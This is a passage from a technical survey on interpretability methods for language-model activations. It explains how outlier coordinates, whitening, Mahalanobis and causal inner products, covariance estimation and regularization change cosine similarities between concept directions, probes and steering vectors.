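| Anger | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happiness | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Sadness | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

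Real angry speech scored 0.717. Removing half of the common part made anger more distinct, but removing all of it left almost nothing that sounded angry. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) similarly reports that forcing all the personality trait directions to be orthogonal made steering substantially weaker, so it orthogonalizes only pairs with cosines above 0.5.

### Outlier dimensions

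A single coordinate can dominate a cosine. Take

u = (12, 1, 1, 1, 1) and v = (12, 1, −1, 1, −1).

The last four coordinates contribute 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 to the dot product, so without the first coordinate the vectors would be at right angles. The first coordinate contributes 144, and both vectors have a squared length of 148, so the cosine is 144/148, or about 0.97. If the first coordinate of v were −12, the cosine would be about −0.97.

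Having many dimensions does little to stop one outlier coordinate from dominating the cosine. If one of 4,096 coordinates has 100 times the standard deviation of the others and a researcher assigns labels at random, the difference of means tends to be 100 times larger along that coordinate. If each of the other coordinates typically contributes 1 to the squared length, the outlier contributes 10,000 and the rest contribute 4,095 together. Two unrelated differences with these typical sizes would have a cosine of about 0.7 or −0.7, depending only on whether the outlier coordinate has the same sign in both.

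If an outlier dimension has the same large value in every activation, that value is part of the shared mean and cancels in a difference of means. It doesn't cancel if it varies from text to text.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) made the problem widely known in *All Bark and No Bite*. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. They drew 500,000 random pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and split each pair's cosine into the contributions of individual coordinates, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖). In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and one coordinate accounted for 99.6 percent of it. In the final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

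A large constant coordinate would raise all cosines without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the top coordinates and checked how well cosines computed from the rest predicted the original ones. In BERT's layer 11, with one coordinate removed, the new cosines explained only 5 percent of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82 percent with one coordinate removed and 23 percent with three removed. Across the models, one to five coordinates largely determined which tokens appeared similar in the later layers.

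They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing a coordinate that dominated the cosine often changed the predictions more than removing an average one, but by far less than its share of the cosine would suggest. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing these coordinates hardly changed the predictions. Many of them responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text, so a high cosine could mean little more than that two tokens were in the same position.

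### Very large activations in recent models

Recent models have even larger outliers, which researchers call *massive activations*. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through open models from eight families. A common test requires a coordinate to exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median coordinate of the same token. In their main analysis, 20 of the 24 models passed this test.

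| Model | Largest coordinate | Median coordinate of that token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 |

Size alone doesn't predict the peak. Models that route each token through only some of their parameters had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than comparable models that use all of them, and three of the four models that failed the test were from the Qwen3.5 family. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, and the residual stream carries them onward from there. The effect of a few coordinates on the cosine can therefore differ greatly between directions taken before and after that layer.

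*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why these coordinates matter less to behavior than to the cosine. In three Llama models and a Qwen3 model, most of the weight matrices that read from the residual stream had unusually small weights for the massive coordinates, while the matrices that write to it did not. The layers therefore keep adding to the massive coordinates but respond weakly to what is already there. The paper's term for this is "read-blindness", but the coordinates are still partly read. Its scores imply that even at the layer where the effect was strongest, the squared weight for a typical massive coordinate in attention's value matrices was 28 to 43 percent of the average.

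Massive activations probably also have a function. The models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied rescale each activation by its overall size before using it, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the information that determines their answer. Training recreated the outlier inside that channel, which the paper presents as evidence that the outlier has a function.

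### What the corrections repair and what they destroy

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured how much typical cosines change after subtracting the mean and then whitening, using 2,000 random vectors from each of seven older models. They also measured the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings on a standard set of word pairs.

| Model | Mean cosine before | Mean cosine after | Match with human ratings before | Match after |
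|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.686 | 0.661 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.477 | 0.586 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 0.718 | 0.734 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.536 | 0.532 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.446 | 0.559 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.263 | 0.620 |

Whitening lowers the mean cosine almost automatically, because subtracting the mean makes the average dot product about zero. Agreement with human ratings is better evidence that the correction helps, and it rose substantially mainly where the original cosines were very high. On a whole-sentence test, whitening lowered agreement from 0.633 to 0.578 for BERT and from 0.840 to 0.786 for SimCSE-BERT. Ono and colleagues also ran ten tests for social bias on each model, and in 22 of the 70 cases whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant. Twelve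 associations lost significance and ten gained it, so the uncorrected cosines were not simply too high.

Simpler corrections repair less but are easier to understand. Subtracting a mean removes the constant offset from raw activations but doesn't change the variance or a difference of means. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it improved most models but not the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates had very high variance. The choice of mean determines what the subtraction removes. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* subtracts the mean of all code when it compares programming languages with each other, which removes whatever all code has in common. When it compares code with English, it subtracts the mean of both together, so the contrast between code and English remains.

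*Standardizing* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the five-coordinate example, dividing the first coordinate by 12 reduces the cosine from 0.97 to 1/5. Standardizing was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human similarity ratings, and it failed to help only in the early layers of BERT. But it gives nearly constant coordinates the same weight as all others. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, a difference of 0.02 between the class means counts as much as a difference of 200 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100, even if differences as small as 0.02 have no effect on the model. Standardizing also scales each coordinate separately. If a hundred coordinates rise and fall together, each can have a standard deviation of 1 while most of the variance still lies along one direction.

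*Dropping outlier coordinates* works well if there are only a few and they carry nothing relevant to the concept. But the researcher has to decide what counts as an outlier. Chen and colleagues require more than 1,000 times the median, while Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' standard threshold is 5 times. Similarly, a researcher who drops the leading principal components has to decide how many to drop. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which helped in general but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

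The discarded part matters more for some concepts than for others. Holmström and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, information about a text's language lies largely outside the two leading components, so removing them would make differences between languages easier to see. But in Moshi, the leading common direction was essential for steering toward anger. Researchers can show how much the cosine depends on this choice by reporting it with and without the correction, along with the largest contribution uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖) from any single coordinate.

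### A shared topic in the texts

These corrections aren't designed to remove overlap that comes from the choice of texts. If most of the texts for a concept are about one topic, the difference of means contains the topic as well as the concept. To test how much this matters, Xenos and colleagues sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topic groups. For each concept they built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single group. They then computed each steering vector relative to the average of all class means, as before.

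The vector from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic's direction. Squaring the cosine shows that 72% of the vector's squared length lay along that direction. The steering score, which combines concept presence, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306 with skewed data. Removing the topic direction from the skewed vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic caused the loss, and removing it did no measurable harm to the concept in this case.

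That repair requires labels for the topic, but researchers often don't know which topic is the problem. Xenos and colleagues' own method needs only labels for the concepts. It finds directions along which activations spread widely for the target concept but not for other concepts, and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them. The resulting vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the planted topic and scored 0.543. The method can't distinguish an accidental topic from one that belongs to the concept, so it could also discard meaning that several concepts share.

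The experiment measured the cosine between a concept and a topic, but the same skew would also affect the cosine between two concepts. Suppose two unrelated concepts both have texts skewed toward the same topic, each concept's vector has a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's vector, and the remaining parts of the two concept vectors are at right angles. The cosine between the concepts would then be 0.849 × 0.849 = 0.72. Subtracting a common mean from all the activations would not change this value, and collecting more texts with the same skew would only make the estimate of it more precise.

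## Which inner product to use: raw, whitened or weighted by covariance

Standardizing the activations changes the cosine between two directions, even though the model stays the same, because cosine depends on the *inner product*, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The dot product is the most common inner product, and researchers who use it seldom mention that it is a choice. Other inner products weight directions by how much the activations vary along them, which can change a cosine of 0 to one near 1 or −1.

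### Three cosines for the same two directions

An inner product on activation space has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The cosine becomes

cos(u, v) = uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) √(vᵀMv)).

If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary or *raw cosine*. The *whitened cosine* uses M = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives the most weight to directions along which activations vary least. The *Mahalanobis cosine* uses M = Σ, so high-variance directions get the most weight. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses the name in this sense, which can be confusing because the better-known Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹.

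Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with variances 100 and 1, so Σ = diag(100, 1). The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) then have a different cosine under each of the three inner products.

| Cosine | Weight M | Inner product | Squared length of each direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Identity | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | Σ | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 0.98 |
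| Whitened | Σ⁻¹ | 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 | −0.98 |

The Mahalanobis cosine makes sense if the two directions are probe weights. The probes score an activation h as h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Both scores depend mostly on h₁, which has a standard deviation of 10 compared with 1 for h₂, so they nearly always agree. The activation (10, 1) scores 11 on one probe and 9 on the other. In general, uᵀΣv is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are their variances. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the probes' scores over the texts used to compute Σ.

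The whitened cosine makes sense if the directions are differences between activations. A step of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first coordinate and a full standard deviation in the second. Measured in standard deviations, the differences are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which point in almost opposite directions. Standardizing each coordinate would give the same cosine here because the two coordinates are uncorrelated.

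### Why probes and differences need opposite weights

Suppose a researcher rewrites all activations in new coordinates by replacing each h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A difference between two activations, v = h₂ − h₁, becomes Ah₂ − Ah₁ = Av. A probe's weights have to change in another way to keep the scores the same. They become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed, because

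(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh.

Suppose a change of units A divides the first coordinate by 10. The differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and their raw cosine falls from 0 to −0.98. Probes that start with the same coordinates become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their raw cosine rises from 0 to 0.98.

The covariance matrix changes too, to AΣAᵀ. For two differences u and v, the whitened inner product in the new coordinates is

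(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

and for two probes the Mahalanobis inner product is

(A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀΣv.

A cancels in both cases, so the whitened cosine of two differences and the Mahalanobis cosine of two probes each keep the same value in any coordinates. If a researcher swaps the weights, A no longer cancels and both cosines depend on the coordinates.

The two cosines are equal if the probes come from the differences. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to build a classifier, sets a probe's weights to w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference of means. For two such probes,

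w₁ᵀΣw₂ = (Σ⁻¹δ₁)ᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹δ₂) = δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂.

The same substitution works for the lengths, so the Mahalanobis cosine of the probes equals the whitened cosine of the differences. In the example, the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the probes (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1), whose Mahalanobis cosine is −0.98. The table's 0.98 and −0.98 are consistent because they describe different pairs of concepts with the same coordinates, which are read as probes for 0.98 and as differences for −0.98. Logistic probes only approximate Σ⁻¹δ, so their Mahalanobis cosine can differ from the whitened cosine of the differences.

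Researchers also compare a probe directly with a difference of means. The version of the cosine that stays the same in all coordinates is then

δ · w / (√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) √(wᵀΣw)).

If δ and w are both (1, 1), their raw cosine is 1, but this formula gives 2 / (√1.01 × √101) = 0.20. The value is lower because the probe's output varies almost entirely with the first coordinate, while the difference, measured in standard deviations, lies almost entirely along the second.

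The choice of inner product also matters in real models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most pairs of truth probes had raw cosines near zero, including pairs whose probes classified each other's data well. Their Mahalanobis cosines, however, tracked how well the probes transferred.

### What a raw cosine assumes

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's representations is incomplete unless it specifies which changes of coordinates leave it true. The paper classifies common measurements by which changes preserve them. Any invertible linear change preserves the number of dimensions that a set of activations spans, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the raw cosine between directions. The same is true of the effective dimension, so other changes of coordinates can alter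 both a cosine and its random baseline.

This is a serious problem wherever a change of coordinates doesn't affect the model's output. In attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, the model takes the dot product of one token's *query* vector with another token's *key* vector. Suppose we edit the weights to divide the first coordinate of every key by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10. All the dot products stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the cosine between two keys that were originally (1, 1) and (1, −1) changes from 0 to −0.98. Many models also rotate queries and keys to encode position, which restricts which edits preserve the output, but Yao and colleagues show that the remaining edits can still change the cosine. None of these edits change the residual stream, so they don't affect cosines computed there.

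For keys, a better measure comes from the queries. The squared distance between two keys becomes (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q. This equals the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Ω reflects how the model uses the keys rather than how the keys vary. Steering vectors might need a similar measure, because their effect depends on how later layers respond, which neither Σ nor Σ⁻¹ measures.

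Yao and colleagues answer several objections to their framework. One is that researchers could simply declare that only rotations and reflections count as harmless changes of coordinates. They reply that this doesn't work for queries and keys, because the architecture allows other changes too. Another objection is that training produces one particular model with one set of coordinates, so the raw cosine is a fact about that model. They agree, but note that this fact concerns only one set of weights and the training run that produced them. To generalize it, researchers would need to show that the cosine is stable across random seeds and training runs, and Yao and colleagues say few studies do this. A third objection is that the framework only relabels assumptions researchers already make. They reply that the dispute over right angles between concepts becomes a precise question once each side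 names its inner product.

The objection about actual coordinates is stronger for the residual stream than for keys. Steering adds a vector in those coordinates, and many models rescale each activation by its raw length before using it. An arbitrary matrix A would change that length, so the computation in these models depends partly on the raw inner product.

Training may also favor the raw inner product. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study a simplified next-token predictor in which texts and tokens reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts. To rule out tokens that contradict the text, the model has to make the dot product between two vectors very large: the difference between two texts that differ in a concept, and the difference between two tokens that differ in the same concept. Each step of gradient descent adds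 a multiple of each vector to the other, so they become more parallel, even though many other pairs of vectors would predict equally well. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the text and token differences was 0.97 to 0.99.

This only partly supports using the raw cosine. The proof covers one piece of the training problem and assumes the vectors start orthogonal and equally long. In LLaMA-2-7B, Jiang and colleagues found that text differences between languages were closer to the matching token differences than to others, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The simulated models also tended to learn nearly orthogonal directions for concepts that depended on each other. In such a model, a raw cosine near zero would not show that two concepts are independent.

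### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed an inner product based on meaning. They start from the model's last step, which scores each possible next token y by the dot product h · γ(y), where h is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's *output vector*. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every h with A⁻ᵀh leaves all the scores unchanged. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it can't determine which inner product to use, and researchers need another principle to choose one.

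Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not separable, because a word can't switch to French and to Russian at once. A *causal inner product* makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal.

A causal inner product would also link probing for a concept to steering it. The difference γ(queen) − γ(king) works as a probe because its dot product with h gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Steering requires a change in h that raises these odds without affecting separable concepts such as capitalization. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product converts the probe into that steering vector if enough separable concepts exist.

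To find one, they assume that if you draw a token at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French tells you almost nothing about its gender. Every token counts once, however rare it is, because language and gender could be correlated in real text. This ties the inner product to Σ_γ, the covariance matrix of the output vectors, and they choose

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ_γ⁻¹v.

This is the whitened inner product applied to differences between output vectors. The steering vector for a concept is Σ_γ⁻¹ times the token difference.

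The theory allows other choices. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and making d concepts orthogonal to each other fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them, so d remain free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among the remaining options. In the two-dimensional example, if the two coordinate axes stand for separable concepts, the raw, whitened and Mahalanobis inner products all keep them orthogonal, yet they give cosines of 0, −0.98 and 0.98 for the mixtures (1, 1) and (1, −1). Checking that separable concepts are orthogonal therefore can't tell a researcher whether a cosine of 0.3 between two overlapping concepts is correct.

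The formula is also easy to misapply to differences between final activations, which need Σ_γ as their weight rather than Σ_γ⁻¹. When output vectors are multiplied by A, final activations are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, so these differences behave like probes with respect to Σ_γ. The whitened cosine of activation differences described earlier uses a different matrix, the covariance of the activations themselves.

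### How well the causal inner product holds up

Park and colleagues tested their formula on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalization and translations between languages. They estimated each direction using between 4 and 63 word pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, though related concepts, such as different verb forms, had larger inner products. Steering toward "female" raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but not the odds of "King" against "king". After the prompt "Long live the", strong enough steering made "queen" the most likely next word.

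The raw inner product did surprisingly well in the same model, since most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it too. The causal inner product mainly corrected particular cases. For example, it reduced the high raw inner products between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. The two inner products differed much more in Gemma-2B, where the raw one didn't reflect the concepts' meanings. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

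Made-up categories also come out nearly orthogonal after whitening (see the section on chance cosines), so these results are weaker evidence than they appear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also points out that the method needs pairs of single tokens that differ in just one concept, and it's unclear what those pairs would be for truthfulness or sycophancy. Even "king" and "queen" differ as playing cards as well as in gender. Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer, whereas many truth and persona directions come from the middle layers.

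In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared 28 contrasts between eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. They acknowledge that whitening alone could produce this, so they examined the pairs that were not orthogonal and found that these followed similarities between languages. Chance doesn't predict that pattern, so it is better evidence than the near-zero values. But related languages also share many spellings, so part of the overlap may reflect similar tokens rather than a representation of the languages themselves.

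Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the causal geometry helps map concepts from one language to another. For 17 models and four language pairs, they found the rotation that best mapped one language's concept directions onto the other's, with and without whitening by Σ_γ. Whitening beat the plain rotation in 50.3 percent of comparisons. They then repeated the test with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances along random directions, and these beat the plain rotation in 51.0 percent. The difference between real and fake matrices was not significant (p = 0.95), so the specific directions in Σ_γ made no detectable contribution. This is evidence against the idea that whitening uncovers a geometry of meaning that languages share, but it doesn't test whether separable concepts are orthogonal within a language.

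The same study found a pattern that fits the theory better. Concept differences between activations leaned toward the low-variance directions of Σ_γ in all 17 models, and more strongly than random directions did in 13 of them. Differences between output vectors leaned toward the high-variance directions. If steering vectors are Σ_γ⁻¹ times token differences, as Park and colleagues propose, we should expect some reversal of this kind, because multiplying by Σ_γ⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance parts. Acharya and colleagues instead suggest that the high-variance directions encode grammar, so word meanings are encoded in the others.

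### Which texts determine Σ

The weighted cosines depend on the texts researchers use to estimate Σ. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.98 on texts where the variances are 100 and 1, so their outputs tend to rise and fall together. On texts where the variances are 1 and 100, their cosine is −0.98, so one output tends to rise when the other falls.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* estimates the covariance Σ from the dataset on which the probe will be used. It uses half of that dataset to estimate Σ and the other half to test the probe, so that overfitting doesn't distort the comparison. The cosine between two probes therefore depends on which of their two datasets is used to estimate Σ.

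Researchers also have to decide whether Σ includes the difference between the classes. The *total* covariance covers all examples together, while the *within-class* covariance measures variation around each class's own mean. For two classes of equal size, the total is the within-class covariance plus δδᵀ/4, where δ is the difference between the class means. Suppose the within-class covariance is diag(100, 1) and the class means are 10 apart along the second coordinate. The total covariance is then diag(100, 26). The Mahalanobis cosine of the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0.98 with the within-class covariance and 74/126 = 0.59 with the total. The probes rank the classes in opposite orders, and only the total covariance reflects that disagreement. Neither cosine depends on the coordinate system, so the choice depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the probes on the whole dataset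 or only within the classes.

For the causal inner product, the equivalent choice is which tokens to include and how to weight them. Acharya and colleagues varied this choice when they measured how strongly concept directions lean toward low-variance directions. Using the whole vocabulary instead of the tokens of particular languages, or subtracting the mean, changed the result by at most 5 percent. Weighting tokens by frequency made the lean about 27 percent stronger.

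*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) derives another inner product from a model's activations and uses it to judge whether a sparse autoencoder's features are distinct enough to tell apart. If at most K features are active at once, the criterion requires the cosine between any two features to be below 1/(2K − 1). For K = 50 the limit is about 0.01, so a small change in the inner product could change whether a set of features passes.

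Whitening also simplifies the random baseline if Σ is well estimated. The baseline for raw cosines depends on the effective dimension because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Whitening with the covariance of the same texts evens out this variation, so the cosine between unrelated differences of means has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, as it does for uniform random vectors.

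### Too few texts

Whitening fails when there are fewer texts than dimensions, because Σ then has no inverse. For example, the activations of 500 texts vary along at most 499 directions, so in 4,096 dimensions the estimated variance is zero along the other 3,597. A *pseudoinverse* inverts Σ within the 499 directions only, but using it makes the whitened activations equally far apart from each other, regardless of the texts' content.

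When whitening makes all the activations equally far apart, the whitened cosine between two differences of means depends only on the labels. Each difference of means is a weighted sum of activations, with weight 1/n₊ for each positive text and −1/n₋ for each negative one, and the cosine between two such sums equals the cosine between their lists of weights. Suppose half the texts are positive for each of two concepts, and 70 percent of the texts that are positive for one are also positive for the other. The whitened cosine is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in any model, and would be the same if random numbers replaced the activations. If the two concepts use separate sets of texts, the whitened cosine is exactly 0.

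The estimate of Σ⁻¹ is still unreliable with only somewhat more texts than dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and a researcher has 8,192 texts for 4,096 dimensions. Random matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the estimated Σ⁻¹ would weight some directions about 34 times as heavily as others purely because of sampling error. With ten times as many texts as dimensions, the range narrows to between 0.47 and 1.73.

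The Mahalanobis cosine needs far fewer texts because it is the correlation between two probes' scores on those texts. If the correlation is 0.3, 500 texts give a standard error of about 0.04, however many dimensions the model has. This holds only if the researcher trained both probes on other texts.

### How regularization changes the cosine

The usual remedy for an unreliable Σ is to add a small constant τ, called a *ridge*, to the variance in every direction, which gives Σ + τI. The ridge guarantees an inverse and limits the influence of directions with very little variance. It also moves both weighted cosines toward the raw one. In the two-dimensional example, the Mahalanobis cosine becomes 99/(101 + 2τ), and the whitened cosine is its negative.

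| Ridge τ | Whitened cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | −0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

A researcher could therefore report any whitened cosine between −0.98 and 0 for the same two directions. The effect of a given τ depends on the scale of Σ, so τ is easier to interpret as a fraction of the average variance, tr Σ/d, which is 50.5 here.

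Some regularization is hard to avoid with real covariance matrices. In the models that Acharya and colleagues studied, the largest variance of the output vectors was between 2,600 and 284,000 times the smallest, and Σ_γ⁻¹ weights the lowest-variance direction more heavily than the highest-variance one by the same factor. They used a ridge of τ = 0.1. If a model's output vectors had length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the average variance would be about 0.0002, and this ridge would cancel nearly all of the whitening, so comparing real and fake covariance matrices would reveal little. If the vectors were 100 times longer, the average variance would be about 2.4, and the ridge would mostly affect the lowest-variance directions. How strong the negative result on carrying concepts between languages is therefore depends partly on the scale of each model's output vectors.

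A ridge also makes the cosine depend on the coordinates again. It adds the same τ in every direction of the researcher's coordinates, so rescaling one coordinate changes the cosine. Yao and colleagues point out that the common penalty on long weight vectors makes probes depend on the coordinates too, because a weight vector's length does. The Mahalanobis cosine between two penalized probes can therefore still change if the researcher standardizes the activations before training.

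## Why different extraction methods give different directions for one concept

Different extraction methods can give different directions for one concept, even with the same activations, labels and inner product. A difference of means, a probe and a principal component each solve a different problem. Their solutions coincide only under special conditions, and more data doesn't necessarily bring them closer together.

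### What each method optimizes

Suppose the activations with a concept and those without it follow two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, each with covariance Σ, whose means differ by δ. With unlimited data, the difference-of-means method gives exactly δ. This result depends only on the two means, not on how the activations spread around them.

The most accurate linear classifier for these clouds has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, as in linear discriminant analysis, and a logistic probe trained without a penalty converges to the same direction. Σ⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance parts of δ, and it can also put weight on a coordinate unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first coordinate, and the same random noise affects both coordinates. Then the difference of means δ is (1, 0), but the best probe has weights close to (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate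 from the first cancels the noise. The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.71. Both are correct, because δ is what the concept adds to an activation and the probe weights are the best linear way to detect it.

The first principal component follows the greatest variance, whether or not the concept causes it. In the previous section's example, the within-class variances were 100 and 1, and the class means were 10 apart along the second coordinate. With classes of equal size, the total variances are 100 and 26, so the first principal component is the first coordinate. It is at right angles to δ, even though the class means are ten standard deviations apart in that direction. The means would have to be about 20 apart for the first component to point along δ, or 33 apart if only a tenth of the texts had the concept.

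Researchers can reduce this problem by applying the analysis to differences within contrasting pairs, which removes whatever the two texts share. Each difference equals m + e, where m is the average difference (the difference of means) and e is the pair's deviation from it. If m is long compared with the deviations and stays in the data, the first component lies close to m. Subtracting m first leaves only the deviations, and the first component's cosine with m could then take any value. Flipping the sign of a random half of the differences beforehand avoids this, because their average is then close to zero and subtracting it removes very little.

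### How far apart two correct directions can be

The cosine between the difference of means and the best classifier is

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / (‖δ‖ ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖).

It equals 1 if the variance is the same in every direction, or if δ lies along a single principal component of Σ. Otherwise it is lower, but never below

2√κ / (1 + κ),

where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest.

A two-dimensional example shows where the bound comes from. Let the variances be κ and 1, and let δ = (a, b). Then Σ⁻¹δ = (a/κ, b), which is κ times as steep as δ. The angle between the two is widest when δ = (√κ, 1), which makes Σ⁻¹δ proportional to (1, √κ). The dot product of (√κ, 1) and (1, √κ) is 2√κ, and each has a squared length of 1 + κ, so the cosine is 2√κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 100, the vectors are (10, 1) and (1, 10), and the cosine is 20/101, or about 0.20. The bound is 0.80 for κ = 4, 0.57 for κ =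 10 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000.

This worst case can occur with an ordinary concept. With δ = (10, 1) and standard deviations of 10 and 1, the class means are one standard deviation apart in each coordinate. The best classifier has an AUROC of 0.84 and the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.76, so both detect the concept fairly well even though the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.20.

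Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, found similarly large gaps in real models. They copied single activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labeled each activation by whether the answer was then correct. They trained a probe on these labels for each of 25 tasks, at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen 2.5 7B. Multiplying a probe's weights w by the covariance of the activations, Σ, should recover the direction of the difference of means, δ, because ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. The product Σw matched the difference of means with a median cosine of 0.99, but the cosine between w and Σw was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

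These probes and differences of means therefore disagreed because of the covariance, not because they had picked up different class differences. But the match doesn't show that either direction represents the intended concept, since an unpenalized linear classifier trained on random labels would come close to passing the same test.

### Penalties, standardizing and small samples

Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on long weight vectors. A strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the fit improves fastest along the difference of means δ if the classes are equal in size, so a strongly penalized probe points along δ. With a weaker penalty, the probe's direction is roughly (Σ + τI)⁻¹δ, where the ridge τ grows with the penalty. The table shows the effect for δ = (10, 1) and variances of 100 and 1, with the weights rescaled so that the larger one is 1.

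| Ridge τ | Probe weights | Cosine with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.10, 1) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.20, 1) | 0.29 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | 0.77 |
| 100 | (1, 0.20) | 0.995 |

Standardizing the activations before training changes the direction that a strongly penalized probe approaches. In this example, the difference of means is proportional to (1, 1) in standardized coordinates, and so are the weights of a strongly penalized probe. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does before comparing probes, gives (0.1, 1) in the original coordinates, which has a cosine of 0.20 with δ. No penalty, however strong, brings the standardized probe any closer to δ. Calculating the cosine without this conversion would give 0.77, but it would mix vectors from two coordinate systems.

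A paper that reports a probe's cosine therefore needs to state both the penalty and how the activations were scaled. For instance, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* specifies a penalty of 10 on activations with a mean of zero and a variance of one.

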